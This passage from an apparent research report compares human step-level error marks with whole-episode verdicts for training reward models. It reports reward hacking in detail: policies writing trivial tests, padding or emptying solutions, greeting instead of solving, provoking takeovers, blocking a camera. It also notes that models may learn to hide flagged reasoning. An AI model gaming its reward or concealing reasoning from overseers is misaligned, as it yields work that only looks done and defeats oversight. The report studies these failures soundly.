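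Asking annotators how late they were takes a few seconds per mark and can wait until all the data have been collected. The highway results suggest that people can estimate their delay well enough on a four-point scale. However, the accuracy of their answers is limited by their hindsight, and someone who never noticed the slip can't say how long ago it happened.

Collecting several marks for the same error is expensive and helps less than one might expect. Suppose annotators are two steps late on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 steps. A single mark then has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 2.5 steps, and the average of nine independent marks has an error of 2.1. Averaging reduces the scatter but not the shared delay, which the trainer has to estimate separately, for example from a few recordings where the moment of the error is known.

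Averaging can also pick a badly wrong step when annotators mark different events. If half mark the slip at step 8 and half mark the crash at step 16, the average is step 12, when the robot started trying to save the cup.

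## Do localised labels reduce reward hacking?

If the robot earns its reward by pressing the delivery sensor with an empty hand, a person can remove that reward by marking the press as wrong. The robot may still not learn to carry the cup, because it may find another behaviour that the reward model scores highly and nobody has marked.

The claim that marks reduce reward hacking has two parts. There is fairly good evidence for the first, that marks stop training from rewarding good results reached by bad means, although human marks are not the only way to do this. There is only weak evidence that a policy trained on marks finds fewer exploits, and some evidence suggests the opposite.

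### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An answer check gives full reward to any solution that ends correctly. If the train solution says that 4 × 60 = 260 and then rounds 260 down to 240, it passes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that an evaluator that discards the intermediate steps cannot distinguish a careful derivation from a guess with invented reasoning. Of the 154 physics solutions with correct answers, 24 contained an error, though most of those errors were minor.

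*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task, using grade-school word problems and a language model with 70 billion parameters. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step that contained a "major mistake", meaning incorrect information or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The researchers labelled every step before the mark as correct and every step from the mark onwards as incorrect, whereas PRM800K has no labels after the first error. After cleaning the data, they had marks on 1,560 solutions.

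They trained one reward model on final answers, using 96 solutions to each training problem. They trained a second on the human marks, starting from the parameters of the first because there were so few marks. Reinforcement learning then consisted of up to five rounds in which the policy generated many candidates, a selection rule kept the best and the policy learned to imitate them. Finally, raters looked for faulty steps in 200 of each system's solutions with correct answers.

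| Training | How the system chose its answer | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, then answer checks | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Five worked examples, then answer checks | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then reward model trained on answers | Same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
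| Imitation, then reward model trained on marks | Same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two systems got almost the same number of answers wrong, but the one trained on answer checks reached far more of its correct answers by faulty reasoning. In one solution, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right total. This supports a general form of the first claim, that when the reward depends only on the answer, training does not penalise faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right one.

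This result doesn't show that human marks are the remedy, because the last two systems are effectively tied. The difference between them is small compared with how much the raters disagreed. The 3.8% would be 0.5% if a fault counted only when both raters saw it, and 7.1% if one rater was enough.

A reward model that had never seen a step label agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it learned to check steps because recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings, and a reward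 model trained on those ratings would learn to reward manipulation. Marks should have a bigger advantage in such settings, but experiments on grade-school arithmetic can't test that.

### Approving a step before its result is known

Some exploits need more than one step. The agent does something early on that looks harmless and collects the reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied these multi-step hacks at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to maximise its reward now plus the rewards it expects later. A MONA agent maximises only

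$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Later rewards never flow back to earlier actions, which amounts to setting the discount factor to zero. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only ones whose steps the overseer approves in advance.

In the first MONA experiment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming task, then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the task thoroughly. The first model also earned reward when its code passed the tests. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9, and the code passes 60% of the thorough ones and all of the trivial ones. An ordinary agent gets $0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5$ for thorough tests and $0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9$ for trivial ones,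 so it learns to write trivial tests. A MONA agent's reward for writing the tests is 0.9 either way, so it has no incentive to prefer the trivial ones.

Across ten training runs for each method, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning reached a high measured reward by writing simple tests that all had the same correct output. Their code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agents had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

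Both methods received the same reward for each step, so step-level labels were not enough to prevent the hack. Cutting off the later reward prevented it, without anyone having to notice that the tests were too easy.

This is a problem for the marks that people usually place, because Farquhar and colleagues found that the protection disappears if approval depends on what actually happened afterwards. In a second task, agents had to judge loan applications without using the applicant's nationality, though the task was designed so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Ordinary agents learned to use it anyway, and MONA agents did not. But when the approval came from letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result, MONA agents used nationality too.

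Marks on decisive errors depend, by definition, on the result. An annotator who watches code pass every test and then marks the test-writing as good work rewards the first half of the hack. First-error labels are closer to what MONA needs, provided the annotator judges each step without reading on. This conflicts with the advice to read ahead in order to place marks more accurately.

Timing also matters more, because a MONA agent can't trace a late penalty back to its cause. A mark that lands two steps late penalises the wrong action. One compromise is to let rewards count towards actions taken a few steps earlier. In a third experiment, an agent in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera, and could cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. The agent cheated more often as its horizon grew, but with noisier approval it needed a longer horizon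 to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without cheating, but a trainer would have to find them.

MONA can also lower performance. On the loan task, the honest agents scored lower because using nationality improved the measured result. More generally, an agent that follows only plans its overseer can appreciate will miss good plans that the overseer can't. The paper's example is AlphaGo's Move 37, which looked like a blunder to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. The researchers don't recommend the method for current systems, whose failures are still fairly easy to spot and fix.

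MONA also does not stop a hack that takes one step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. The approval came from language models or, in the grid world, from a computed value function, so the experiments tested one use of step rewards but not human marks.

### Training against step scores

The second claim is about what happens when a policy is trained for hundreds of updates to raise its score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a process reward model favours steps that look plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested this by training small policies on step scores alone, using problems from AIME, a difficult competition for high-school students.

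One of their reward models, from the Qwen family, had learned to locate the first wrong step, and a solution's score was its lowest step score. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to write "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stop, which earned full reward because that sentence contains no error.

The other reward model, Skywork, estimated the chance that a solution would succeed, and its score for the last step counted as the score for the whole. Here the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never got past 3–4%. The policy produced elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of the gain was mere style, the team had the solutions reworded without changing the mathematics:

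| Solutions to unseen problems | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Rewording ordinary solutions barely changes the scores of such reward models, so the policy must have found phrasings unusually effective at raising them. Accuracy hardly moved during training, so much of the other 57% probably came from wrong content that still scored well rather than from better reasoning.

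The policy completely defeated the Qwen reward model, even though Qwen had seemed more robust than Skywork. When the team changed the numbers in a question but left the solution alone, Qwen's score fell by 0.85 on average, against 0.45 for a larger version of Skywork. The team also searched for strings of 100 tokens (short pieces of text) that would raise the score of flawed solutions. On solutions not used in the search, the best string raised the small Skywork model's score from 0.305 to 0.924, using mostly connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The same attack slightly lowered Qwen's scores.

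The likely reason is that someone attacking with a flawed solution has to hide the flaw, which a lowest-score rule makes hard, while a policy in training can avoid the flaw by not attempting the problem. ProcessBench measures how well a model finds errors in existing solutions, so a good result on it is weak evidence of how well a reward model will hold up in training.

The conditions were harsh because the policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and could solve hardly any of the problems. The reward had little good reasoning to reinforce, and exploits were almost the only way to score higher. Tiwari and colleagues also don't say whose labels trained the two reward models, so the results are indirect evidence about human marks.

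Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, gave step scores a fairer test. They trained their reward model on the human labels in PRM800K and used policies of up to 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 problems of moderate to high difficulty. With a rule based on the lowest step score, the policy built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 39.5% to 49.3% on average over five mathematics benchmarks. Training the same model on verified final answers gave 48.3%, and took more than three times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. A reward model trained on human marks can therefore produce real improvement, but the experiments also show that combining the scores differently can easily ruin the training.

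### Sums, averages and minimums

Annotators mark individual steps, but a policy trains on a total, so the trainer has to choose a rule for combining the step scores. Each rule rewards some behaviour that no annotator approved. The table below applies three rules to the train problem. The flawed solution has the step scores from the earlier example (0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.90), the correct one scores 0.90 at step 4, and each harmless extra sentence scores 0.98.

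| What the policy writes | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 4.63 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Flawed solution | 3.93 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Flawed solution plus five harmless sentences | 8.83 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| One harmless opening sentence, scored 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The padded flawed solution has a higher sum than the correct one. Padding also raises the average, though not enough here to overtake the correct solution, and leaves the minimum unchanged. But the policy that writes one safe sentence and stops has both the highest average and the highest minimum.

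Cheng and colleagues' training run collapsed at step 25 when they added up rewards in the usual way, which credits each step of a solution with its own reward plus all later rewards. By step 80 of training, the policy averaged around 30% on the benchmarks, well below where it had started. It had learned to plan without solving anything. In one flawed solution from their training data, the three opening planning steps got credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the six calculation steps that followed all got negative credit. The update therefore made the planning more likely and the calculation less likely, even though the solution was wrong. Adding a reward for verified answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse, which again came at step 25.

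Summing step rewards can favour longer or shorter solutions, depending on what step quality the trainer scores as zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the reward for a step as $\ln q_t$, the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. These rewards are never positive, and their sum is the logarithm of the product score from PRM800K's reward model. An extra step can never raise the total, so a policy does best by writing as little as possible, and an empty solution gets the maximum of zero.

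**Averages.** An average seems to remove the effect of length, but it makes the boundaries between steps worth manipulating. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried a reward of

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct and $y$ is 1 if the reward model accepts the whole solution and 0 otherwise. The policy began splitting simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later on, with separate steps for parts of a basic addition.

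If one step is wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the reward by only about 0.01, but the training algorithm can magnify this small incentive. It generates 16 solutions to each problem, subtracts their average reward from each solution's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. When all 16 get the same verdict, their rewards differ only in the step average, and dividing by the standard deviation makes those small differences count as much as the difference between right and wrong solutions.

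Rahman and colleagues also tested a rule that gave each step a reward of $1/n$ if it was correct and $-1/n$ if not, where $n$ is the number of steps in the solution. The program then compared each step's reward with the average across all steps in all the solutions. Each step in a correct ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a correct solution written as one step earned 1, far above the average. The policy therefore learned to put its whole solution into one step. Step labels then no longer help locate an error, because they cover the whole solution at once.

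**Minimums.** The rule that worked best for Cheng and colleagues makes the worst step decide the value of the solution. If the worst step is step $w$ and $r_i$ is the reward model's score for step $i$, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Padding a solution adds no reward, and a good opening can't make up for a bad calculation. In the nine-step solution above, every step got negative credit, and the first incorrect step got the largest penalty. This is close to what a first-error label means, which may be why such labels suit this way of assigning credit.

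The minimum only delayed the hacking. At about training step 270, the step-score reward kept rising while the rate of correct answers dropped sharply, and the same thing happened in every experiment that relied on step scores alone. The policy had begun answering mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model processes text from left to right, so a step's score can't depend on whether anything follows it. A polite phrase contains no mathematical error, so it scored highly.

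This time, verified answers helped. When 800 of the 8,000 problems had them, training with the minimum stayed stable and the average benchmark score rose from 49.3% to 53.3%. The gain in stability is more convincing than the gain in accuracy, which came mostly from one of the five benchmarks. The policy scored 82.5% on that benchmark with verified answers and 60.0% without them, while its averages over the other four were 46.0% and 45.4%. The two other starting models gained 2 and 3 points from combining the minimum with verified answers.

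Reward hacking can occur even when answers are verified. In a run that doubled the weight of the step scores, the policy began producing long, highly repetitive responses that still contained the right answer. The answer check accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates.

A telescoping reward, like the one for the Playhouse agents, does not increase with padding because it depends only on where the episode ends up. The remaining weakness is that a policy can learn to make the end look good, as happened in the Skywork experiment. The reward there was the score at the last step, which depended on how the solution looked at that point, and the policy learned a style that looked successful.

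Counting problems of this kind also arise when a model's output is compared with text that people wrote. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to criticise answers and rewarded it for covering the points in human critiques. The model learned to produce far too many criticisms, because nothing penalised the irrelevant ones. The researchers then switched to a measure that penalised irrelevant criticisms, but with longer training the model repeated the same criticism over and over. They then told the program that compares the critiques to check for repetition first.

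### Avoiding the supervisor

A takeover penalty creates the same incentive as a first-error label. Under RLIF's reward, a robot that never moves gets the highest possible total unless the supervisor also takes over when it is idle. Like the policy that writes one harmless sentence, the robot avoids a penalty because it has made no mistake that anybody could mark.

If takeovers carry no penalty, the opposite exploit is possible, and the system can learn to provoke them. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for a simulated car that learns from a human driver. The algorithm estimates the value of an action from what happens next, including anything the human does. A car near the edge of the road might therefore learn to veer off it, because the human will then take over and drive well, and the car would look competent in training but fail without a human.

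To prevent this, Huang and colleagues charge the car for causing a takeover, but the size of the charge depends on the mistake:

$$C = 1 - \frac{a \cdot a^H}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert a^H\rVert}$$

Here $a$ is the car's action and $a^H$ is the human's. Each consists of a steering value and a throttle or brake value. If the car accelerates straight ahead and the human brakes, the cost is 2. If both set the throttle to 0.5, but the car steers at 0.1 and the human at 0.2, the cost is about 0.02. The cost applies only at the first step of each takeover, because the car's action at that step prompted the human to take over.

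According to Huang and colleagues, an earlier driving study by Li and colleagues (2022) found that this graded cost worked better than a fixed one. That makes sense if a fixed cost discourages driving itself. When a trivial disagreement adds as much to the total as a near-collision, the safest way for the car to keep the total down is to do very little. A graded cost penalises small mistakes only slightly, so the car has less reason to avoid driving. However, the formula compares only the direction of the two actions, so a car that brakes a tenth as hard as the human does would incur no cost.

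### Are the marks to blame?

A defender of marks can reply that the marks did not cause these failures. A learned reward model, not the annotators who labelled PRM800K, gave "Happy Birthday" a high score as a solution to a mathematics problem. Its training data contained nothing similar, and the rule for combining scores allowed the model being trained to exploit the error.

Much of this reply is right. Cheng and colleagues kept the same marks and reward model and changed only the rule for combining scores, which delayed the collapse from step 25 to about step 270, so the old rule caused the early collapse. The later collapse came partly from a reward model that can't detect whether a solution is finished, and partly from leaving that model unchanged while the policy moved further from the solutions the model was trained on. Someone marking the policy's latest outputs would notice a birthday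 greeting immediately. Cheng and colleagues suggest something similar, retraining the reward model as the policy changes.

But part of the problem is how the mark is defined. A person applying the first-error convention to the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" would correctly label it "no error". Even a perfect reward model trained on unlimited first-error labels would give the sentence full marks, because the labels record whether a step is wrong, not whether the solution makes progress. A verdict on the whole episode would fail an empty answer but pass a correct answer with bad reasoning. This is a good argument for collecting both kinds of label, and it fits the finding that a small share of verified answers stabilised training. Progress labels, like those in the Playhouse, would also close this gap, because an empty answer makes no progress.

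Penalising reasoning that annotators flag can also teach a model to hide that reasoning instead of abandoning it, and no change to the scoring rule removes this risk.

It is still unsettled whether marks make hacking worse. Policies exploit step scores, but they can also exploit reward models trained on whole-episode verdicts. *ScalePRM* comes closest to a direct test. Rahman and colleagues trained three reward models on labels for about 63,000 solutions of the same kind. The first learned only the verdict on the whole solution, the second learned step labels as well, and the third learned step labels with written explanations. They then used each model to train a policy in the same way, with the model's final verdict as the reward.

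| Reward model learned from | Policy's average accuracy, with format rules | When the reward broke down, without format rules |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 33.5% | About step 400 |
| Verdicts and step labels | 34.0% | Steps 50 to 100 |
| Verdicts, step labels and explanations | 41.1% | Steps 50 to 100 |

The format rules required exactly one answer and nothing after it. Without them, the policies learned to add an unrelated problem that they could solve, and the reward models gave full marks for it. This happened much sooner with the two reward models that had step labels than with the one that didn't. With the rules in place, step labels alone added half a percentage point, and most of the benefit came from the explanations. Policies trained with the version that included explanations scored 47.4% over six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for policies trained by checking answers against the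 ground truth.

These results don't support the idea that step labels by themselves make a reward harder to exploit. But a language model supplied all the labels, so the experiment doesn't show what effect human marks would have had. Uesato and colleagues used human marks, but they trained their two reward models on very different amounts of data and ran only five rounds of fairly gentle optimisation. Lightman and colleagues used human marks on a larger scale but did not train a policy.

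In the missing experiment, people would give each episode a verdict and also mark its critical step. Researchers would train two reward models of the same size, one on the verdicts and one on the marks, and then optimise identical policies against them for the same number of updates. People who had not seen the scores would inspect the behaviour that each reward model rated most highly. Training would also have to run long enough for reward hacking to appear. Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule looked stable for more than 200 steps, so a study that stopped there would have reported no reward hacking.

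## Can the critical moment be found without a human marking it?

Verdicts on whole episodes are often easy to get, since a program can check a final answer and anyone can see that a cup has fallen on the floor. If a trainer could learn enough from these verdicts, nobody would need to mark the critical moment.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that if the training data cover the right situations, learning from each episode's total reward is statistically no harder than learning from a reward at every step, up to factors that grow polynomially with episode length. They conclude that any advantage of step labels in experiments probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the total rewards.

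### How totals can stand in for step rewards

The method starts with a fixed set of recorded episodes, each with its total reward $R$. The program looks for a step-by-step reward $\hat r$ whose sums match those totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{\text{episodes}} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

It then fills in the missing step rewards and passes the episodes to any algorithm that expects them. When the program uses $\hat r$ to predict a policy's return, the error is at most a constant times

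$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of episodes, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rewards and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure.

The coverage measure $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often that pairing appears in the recordings. Suppose a robot goes left or right at each of 20 steps, and in the recordings it chose by coin toss. A policy that always goes left takes each left turn twice as often as in the recordings, so $C = 2$. But it produces the full sequence of 20 left turns $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as often. Earlier analyses of learning from totals generally depended on ratios between whole episodes, like the $2^{20}$ here.

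Totals are enough because other episodes narrow the possibilities, even though a penalty at step 8 and one at step 15 can give the dropped-cup episode the same total. Suppose the robot can enter by the left or right door, then put the cup down quickly or gently, and the recordings include all four combinations. If the fitted reward is one point too high for the left door, it must be one point too low for both ways of putting the cup down to keep the totals right. It must then be one point too high for the right door too. Every episode gains a point at the door and loses it at the table, so the error doesn't affect which policy looks best.

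The proof generalises this idea. If a situation appears often in the recordings, the error accumulated before it can't vary much, because what follows can't cancel several different errors at once. So situations where the error varies a lot must be rare in the recordings, and good coverage keeps them fairly rare under the new policy.

However, the fitted reward in this example is wrong at every step. The theorem shows that a trainer may not need to know the critical moment, but it doesn't show that the moment can be identified from totals.

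### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem's bound omits constants, and its polynomial factors can be large. For example, doubling the episode length multiplies the number of episodes required by eight. The theorem also assumes that the program can find the best-fitting reward, however long the search takes.

More importantly, the totals have to measure what the trainer wants. An answer check also rewards faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, and with more of these checks the reward model only learns more reliably to reward such reasoning.

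The coverage assumption is also much less helpful for language models. When each word is an action, the situation is all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of situations then becomes essentially the same as coverage of whole episodes. In the left-or-right example, $C$ would rise from 2 to a million. Known guarantees for step rewards get worse too, so the theorem gives little indication of which kind of label works better in practice.

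Another gap is that the main theorem uses numerical totals, while many real verdicts are just yes or no. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, split each episode into $m$ equal segments and gave the learner one piece of feedback per segment. When the feedback was a noisy total, the number of segments hardly mattered. When it was a yes/no verdict, the learner's cumulative shortfall against the best policy was, in the worst case, at least proportional to

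$$e^{H r_{\max}/2m}\sqrt{m}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step. The table shows this factor for an episode of 20 steps with $r_{\max}=1$.

| Verdicts per episode | Factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22,026 |
| 2 | 210 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 20 | 7 |

This is because a yes/no verdict gives little information about episodes with extreme totals. In this model, an episode with a total of 10 gets a "yes" 99.995% of the time and one with a total of 12 gets it 99.999% of the time, so verdicts barely distinguish them. Real tasks need not have such extreme totals, but the result suggests that even a few verdicts within an episode can help a lot. Liu and colleagues also let the learner choose where to divide the episode. Their bound showed no substantial benefit from fitting the divisions to the episode's content, and equal segments were best.

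Jia and colleagues' theorem also applies only to recorded data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that collect their own episodes. With good coverage, totals were again almost as good as step rewards. But step rewards can matter even when episodes are short. They constructed a family of two-step problems in which the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of features $d$ if the learner receives only totals, but roughly as $d^2$ if it receives step rewards.

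### The change in the chance of success

A program that can restart an episode from the middle has a more direct way to find the critical moment. It can run a fixed policy $\mu$ many times from each point and measure how much each action changes the expected result. This change is the advantage, which COACH estimates from a trainer's presses:

$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$$

Here $V^\mu(s)$ is the expected return from situation $s$, and $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\mu$ afterwards. If the robot's chance of delivering the cup is 90% before the slip and 10% after it, the slip has an advantage of −0.8. The step with the most negative advantage is close to what this report calls the decisive error.

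Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage function of any policy $\mu$ can serve as a process reward. Over another policy's episodes, $\mu$'s advantages add up, on average, to that policy's return minus $\mu$'s. Since $\mu$'s return is fixed, the policy with the highest average total advantage is also the best policy for the original task.

The same is not true of $Q^\mu$, although some methods use estimates of it as step rewards. Suppose the current policy lifts the cup by its rim and succeeds 60% of the time. Lifting it by the handle always succeeds if the robot then moves carefully, but the current policy would move carelessly and drop it.

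| Episode | Chance of success | Sum of $Q^\mu$ | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle, then careful carrying | 100% | 0 + 1 = 1 | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 |
| Rim, then any carrying | 60% | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Adding up $Q^\mu$ favours the rim because the sum counts the same 60% chance twice. The advantages correctly favour the handle, but the first advantage is −0.6, which penalises a good choice because the current policy would waste it. An advantage can therefore be a valid training reward but a poor guide to where a person would see a mistake.

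### Continuing from every step

Written reasoning is easy to restart from any step. Monte Carlo estimation, which produced the labels for *SCAN* and Math-Shepherd, has a language model continue the solution several times from each step and checks the final answers. A soft label is the fraction of continuations that succeed. A hard label is "right" if at least one succeeds and "wrong" otherwise.

The following invented counts show what might happen if two models each wrote eight continuations from the train solution.

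| Continue after | Weaker model succeeds | Stronger model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 (correct) | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Step 3 (correct) | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Step 4 (4 × 60 = 260) | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Step 5 (the train goes 260 km) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

With hard labels, the weaker model places the first error at step 3 and the stronger one places it at step 5, so both miss the actual first error at step 4. Ding and colleagues found the same pattern of early and late marks. The label depends on which model continues the solution, even though the correctness of the step doesn't.

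More continuations don't solve this problem and can make it worse. If a model recovers from an error 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 57%. With 64 continuations the chance is 99.9%, so the error will almost always get the hard label "right".

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared hard labels from seven models with the human labels in PRM800K. The models' labels matched the human ones on only 61% to 67% of steps, and a general model with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. To improve the labels, the researchers had another language model read the successful continuations, and they counted a continuation as a failure if it had succeeded by explicitly correcting the step in question. This raised the match to between 67% and 71%.

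They then trained a reward model on the filtered labels and, wherever its score differed from a label by more than a threshold, replaced the label with the score. They retrained the reward model and repeated the process with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The reward model's ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the filtered labels and 57.4 with the revised ones, about the same as that of a reward model trained on PRM800K's human labels.

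A reward model that revises its own labels could reinforce its mistakes, but the ProcessBench labels came from human experts, so the improvement is probably real. The reward model helped less with choosing answers. When it picked one of eight solutions from a 14-billion-parameter model, 75.9% of its choices were correct on average, compared with 75.8% for taking the most common answer. The researchers did not use the reward model in reinforcement learning.

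### Finding the moment from verdicts alone

Restarting from the middle of an episode is much harder with a physical robot, because someone would have to put everything back exactly where it was. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) uses only recorded episodes and labels for whether the behaviour stayed acceptable to learn a safety rule that nobody has written down. It assumes that once an episode breaks the rule, it stays unacceptable.

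Their network gives each step $k$ a factor $c_k$ between 0 and 1. The probability that the episode is still acceptable after step $t$ is the product

$$c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_t$$

This resembles the formula for first errors, except that the label doesn't give the position, so the network has to infer it by comparing episodes. Ordinary carrying occurs in both accepted and rejected episodes, so giving it a low factor would wrongly make the accepted ones look unsafe. If slips occur mainly in rejected episodes, giving the slips a low factor fits the labels better.

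Each step then adds $-\ln c_t$ to the episode's total, and the policy has to keep the average total below a limit. To make at least 90% of episodes acceptable, Low and colleagues set this limit at $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$. A single step with a factor of 0.3 adds 1.20, more than eleven times the limit.

In 12 simulated tasks, policies trained this way stayed within the hidden safety limit on average. The inferred costs tended to peak near the step where the true accumulated cost crossed the limit. The episode became unacceptable at that step, but earlier steps may have added most of the cost.

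The main experiments also used more than one verdict per episode, given at checkpoints. If an episode was acceptable at step 20 but not at step 40, the labels showed that the violation happened in between. A separate experiment used only a final verdict. The table compares average safety costs. A cost above 25 breaks the limit.

| Task | Checkpoint labels, 1,000 episodes | Final verdict only, 5,000 episodes |
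|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 21.3 | 50.8 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 26.6 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 6.2 |

With final verdicts, two of the four policies broke the limit despite having five times as many episodes. Checkpoint labels provide much of the information in a mark. Since violations are irreversible, a person who marks the moment of violation has in effect labelled every checkpoint.

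The simulator supplied the labels in these experiments. A small study used a human annotator instead, who watched a simulated two-legged runner and recorded whether it fell within 150 steps. After training with TraCeS on 100 of these labels, the runner stayed upright in 66.7% of test episodes, compared with 50.0% and 33.3% for two other methods that learn from sparse labels. Each figure is an average over only three training runs, and the standard deviation for TraCeS was 17 percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain. The study also didn't test whether the inferred costs matched the moments a person would have marked.

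Hindsight PRIOR, a 2024 method by Verma and Metcalf, looks for important moments in episodes that people have compared. It trains a network to predict what will happen next and measures how much weight the network gives to each earlier state. An extra loss then trains the reward model to assign more of the episode's reward to the states with the most weight. A robot's slip affects much of what follows, so it would probably get a large share of the reward. Turning a corner might too, because it changes everything the robot sees, even though it doesn't affect which episode a person prefers.

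### Reward models without human marks

Gadetsky and colleagues tested the value of human labels unusually directly. They trained a reward model on PRM800K's human labels, using the same solutions and type of network as for their reward model without annotators. The model trained without human labels chose a correct solution from eight candidates 60.1% of the time, and the one trained with them did so 60.0% of the time. However, this test barely distinguishes between reward models, since all those they tried scored between 60.0% and 60.8%.

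The difference was larger in reinforcement learning, even though both reward models used the minimum rule that Cheng and colleagues developed. Training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy collapsed within 50 iterations against the human-labelled reward model, but finished without signs of reward hacking against the unlabelled one. A general-purpose policy of the same size eventually exploited both reward models. The cause of the difference is unclear, but the result is further evidence that human marks alone don't prevent reward hacking.

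The unlabelled reward model was less accurate at finding errors. The table compares average scores on ProcessBench.

| Where the training labels came from | Score |
|---|---|
| Synthetic errors in logical arguments (Chi and Wang) | 19.2 |
| Continuations, uncorrected | 30.4 |
| A language model's judgement (Gadetsky and colleagues) | 48.4 |
| Human labels in PRM800K | 56.5 |
| Continuations with noise-aware training | 57.4 |
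| Continuations with other filtering, 1.5 million examples | 73.5 |

The highest score in the table came from automatic labels. However, the reward models started from different language models and learned from different amounts of data, so the scores don't cleanly rank the label types.

Synthetic errors worked better on tasks closer to the training data. Chi and Wang used their reward model to choose among eight solutions to each problem in seven sets of reasoning tasks, mostly logic tests. When a Qwen model wrote the solutions, the reward model's average accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 56.7% when the original Qwen model did the choosing and 61.0% for the best released mathematics model. Knowing where each error is therefore seems useful, but the errors have to resemble the ones the reward model will be used to judge.

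### Finding the decisive step in an agent's run

Automatic methods have been less successful with failed agent runs. When Zhang and colleagues introduced the Who&When dataset in 2025, their best method identified the exact decisive step in 14.2% of cases. Results were higher in 2026, when the best system in *SearchAuditor* reached 44.89% and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 76.8% on the *TRAJDEBUG* customer-service runs.

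Models have almost certainly improved, but these figures don't measure by how much. The runs differ in length and difficulty, and Gemini had extra information about the task and the failure.

The ground-truth labels also depend partly on models. In both 2026 datasets, annotators had seen models' suggestions, so a system can score well by sharing those models' tendencies.

### When human marks are still worth collecting

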